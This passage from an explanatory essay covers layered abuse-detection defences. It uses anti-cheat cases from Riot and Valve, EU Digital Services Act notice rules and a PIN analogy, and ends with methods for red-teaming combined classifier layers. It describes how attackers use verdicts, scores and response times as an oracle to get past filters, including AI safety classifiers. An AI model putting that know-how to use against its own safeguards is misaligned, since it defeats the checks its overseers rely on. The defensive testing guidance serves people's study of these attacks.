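| Five-day delay, ten tests at once | 15 | 5 | 75% |

The delay gives cheaters five more days before the first ban, and is worthwhile only because each test also takes at least five days. A cheat developer with ten accounts can run the tests at the same time and recover most of the advantage. Delays therefore work best when new accounts are hard to get. Riot has tried to reduce the supply, and mirageofpenguins, in */dev*, reports that the company removed 3.5 million bot-created accounts before anyone had sold them.

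The same 2024 post reports that until *League of Legends* adopted Vanguard, cheaters played more than 45 games before being banned, and that this then fell to fewer than 10. Most of the remaining delay was deliberate. The share of ranked games with a cheater fell to about 1 in 200, but Riot attributes much of the early drop to Vanguard's preventive features, so these figures do not show what the delay contributed.

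Other players suffer during the delay. A game of *League of Legends* normally has ten players, so a cheater who plays nine games before being banned can spoil games for up to 81 other people. Slow enforcement can also attract more cheaters. Riot Games' *Vanguard hits new bans per second record* describes a holiday break when the company released no new detections and the number of cheaters evading the existing ones grew.

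Riot planned to undo some of the harm with a feature that returns the ranking points players lose to a cheater. The harm from most of the attacks discussed earlier cannot be undone like this. Nobody can take back a stolen passport number or instructions for making a weapon, and ransomware may destroy files within minutes. In those cases an operator should block the harmful input immediately and could at most delay the account ban.

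An immediate block gives attackers an oracle again, though. In *Counter-Strike 2*, a newer version of Valve's system cancels the match as soon as it detects a cheater. Rocket League (2026) announced a similar rule, under which cancelled matches don't affect players' ratings, but it still issues bans for bots in waves. Cancelling the match protects the other players, but it also lets the cheat's developer find out immediately that the game detected the cheat.

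### The case against secrecy

People whom a system wrongly blocks need to know why. According to Valve's *I've been VAC banned*, the company does not disclose which program led to a ban, because it believes this would only help cheat developers. Users cannot appeal a ban, but Valve removes it if its own investigation finds a mistake.

The wiki page describes more than 12,000 wrongful bans in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, caused when Steam, Valve's game store, updated files while the game was running. Valve reversed the bans and gave the players a free game. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Valve reversed what it called a small number of wrongful bans in *Counter-Strike 2*. Complaints can draw attention to an error that affects many players at once, but an error that affects a single player with unusual software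 is much less likely to be noticed.

Valve keeps a ban in place no matter who was using the account. Riot's figures suggest how many people such a strict policy could harm. Chavez reports that Riot banned 3.6 million *VALORANT* accounts for cheating over four years, and that it eventually reverses 4% of cheating bans because the account had been stolen. If that rate held throughout, Riot would have reversed about 144,000 of those bans.

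Riot reports a false positive rate of less than 1 in 10,000 bans for *League of Legends*. This figure excludes stolen accounts and counts only errors that Riot has recognised. Because it is a share of bans, it can't be compared directly with a false positive rate measured over all harmless users. The post acknowledges that Vanguard operates in "near-complete opacity", which makes the figure hard for outsiders to check.

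EU law limits how much some operators can hide. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to services that host users' content, such as social networks. When such a service removes or demotes content or suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaches its terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the rule and facts the decision relied on, any use of automated tools, and how to contest the decision. The article does not apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, so spam is largely exempt.

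The explanation is due by the date the restriction takes effect. A platform can therefore take time to decide on a ban, but it can't secretly demote someone's posts to avoid alerting them. The article does not expressly require the platform to reveal the classifier's score or which layer flagged the content. A notice that quotes the post and the rule it broke gives an honest user something to dispute and helps an attacker less than a score would.

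Appeals are also an oracle, because an attacker can contest a decision to learn more about it. Chavez notes that cheaters often falsely claim that someone stole their account. But an appeal that takes days and needs human review is far too slow for a search with thousands of tests.

Engineers and administrators need much more detail than users, such as scores and rule names. The operator can store these details internally and send the user only a random reference number, which support staff can look up. Keeping them from attackers is harder for companies that sell filters to other organisations, because an attacker may be able to buy the product and see the same diagnostics as any administrator.

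The more general objection is that secrets get out. Employees leave, customers publish screenshots, and researchers reverse-engineer products, as Skylight did with Cylance's. Under a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, designers should assume that the enemy knows the system. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that their framework follows this principle because it hides only how important the features are. Their argument is only partly convincing, because their method loses much of its value if an attacker learns which features the detection model uses.

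Limiting feedback can be legitimate even when the design is public. For example, how a cash machine checks a four-digit PIN is public knowledge, but a thief with three tries has only a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN if all PINs are equally likely. If the machine showed which digits were correct, ten tries would always be enough. The bank can also replace the PIN if someone learns it.

Classifiers fit this comparison imperfectly because they depend on patterns in public data, which a random PIN does not. A spam filter has to react to words that anyone can find in spam, so an attacker can often guess enough to succeed without any feedback. But some parts of a classifier can work like a PIN, such as the random numbers in Blacklight's fingerprints or a random division of features in Predict-Detect. After a leak, an operator can replace these much more easily than the whole design.

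### Testing a combined defence

Developers should run the same inputs through every layer and record all the scores. In a cascade, this includes sending later layers inputs they would normally never receive, since otherwise nobody can tell what the early layers wrongly let through. Developers can then measure how many attacks each layer catches that all the others miss.

Suppose Layer A misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. Layer B misses 80, including 50 that A missed. Layer C misses 200, including only 20 that A missed. C is much weaker than B by itself, but A and C together miss 20 attacks, while A and B together miss 50. The same comparison on harmless inputs shows how many new false alarms each layer adds.

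To measure a layer's value against adaptive attackers, testers need to attack the complete defence, then remove that layer and attack again with the same limits on time and queries. Replaying the old attacks without the layer would underestimate its value, as with Anthropic's replayed prompts.

Testers should also vary what the attackers can see. The invented figures below show the share of attacks that succeed against two defences when attackers make the same number of queries against each.

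| What the attackers receive | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 4% |
| Verdicts | 5% | 5% |
| Verdicts and the layer that refused | 40% | 8% |
| Scores from every layer | 70% | 12% |

A test with verdicts alone would make the two defences look equally good. Defence X depends heavily on keeping its scores secret, so leaking them in an email header could ruin it, while Defence Y would lose much less. The row without feedback shows how often attacks prepared on other systems already succeed, and limiting feedback can't reduce that share.

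If a layer only records inputs or delays its penalties, the test should also measure how much harm attackers do before anyone acts. Testers can check whether the layer is hidden by trying to distinguish flagged inputs from unflagged ones using their replies and response times. If they do better than chance, attackers can use the layer as an oracle too.
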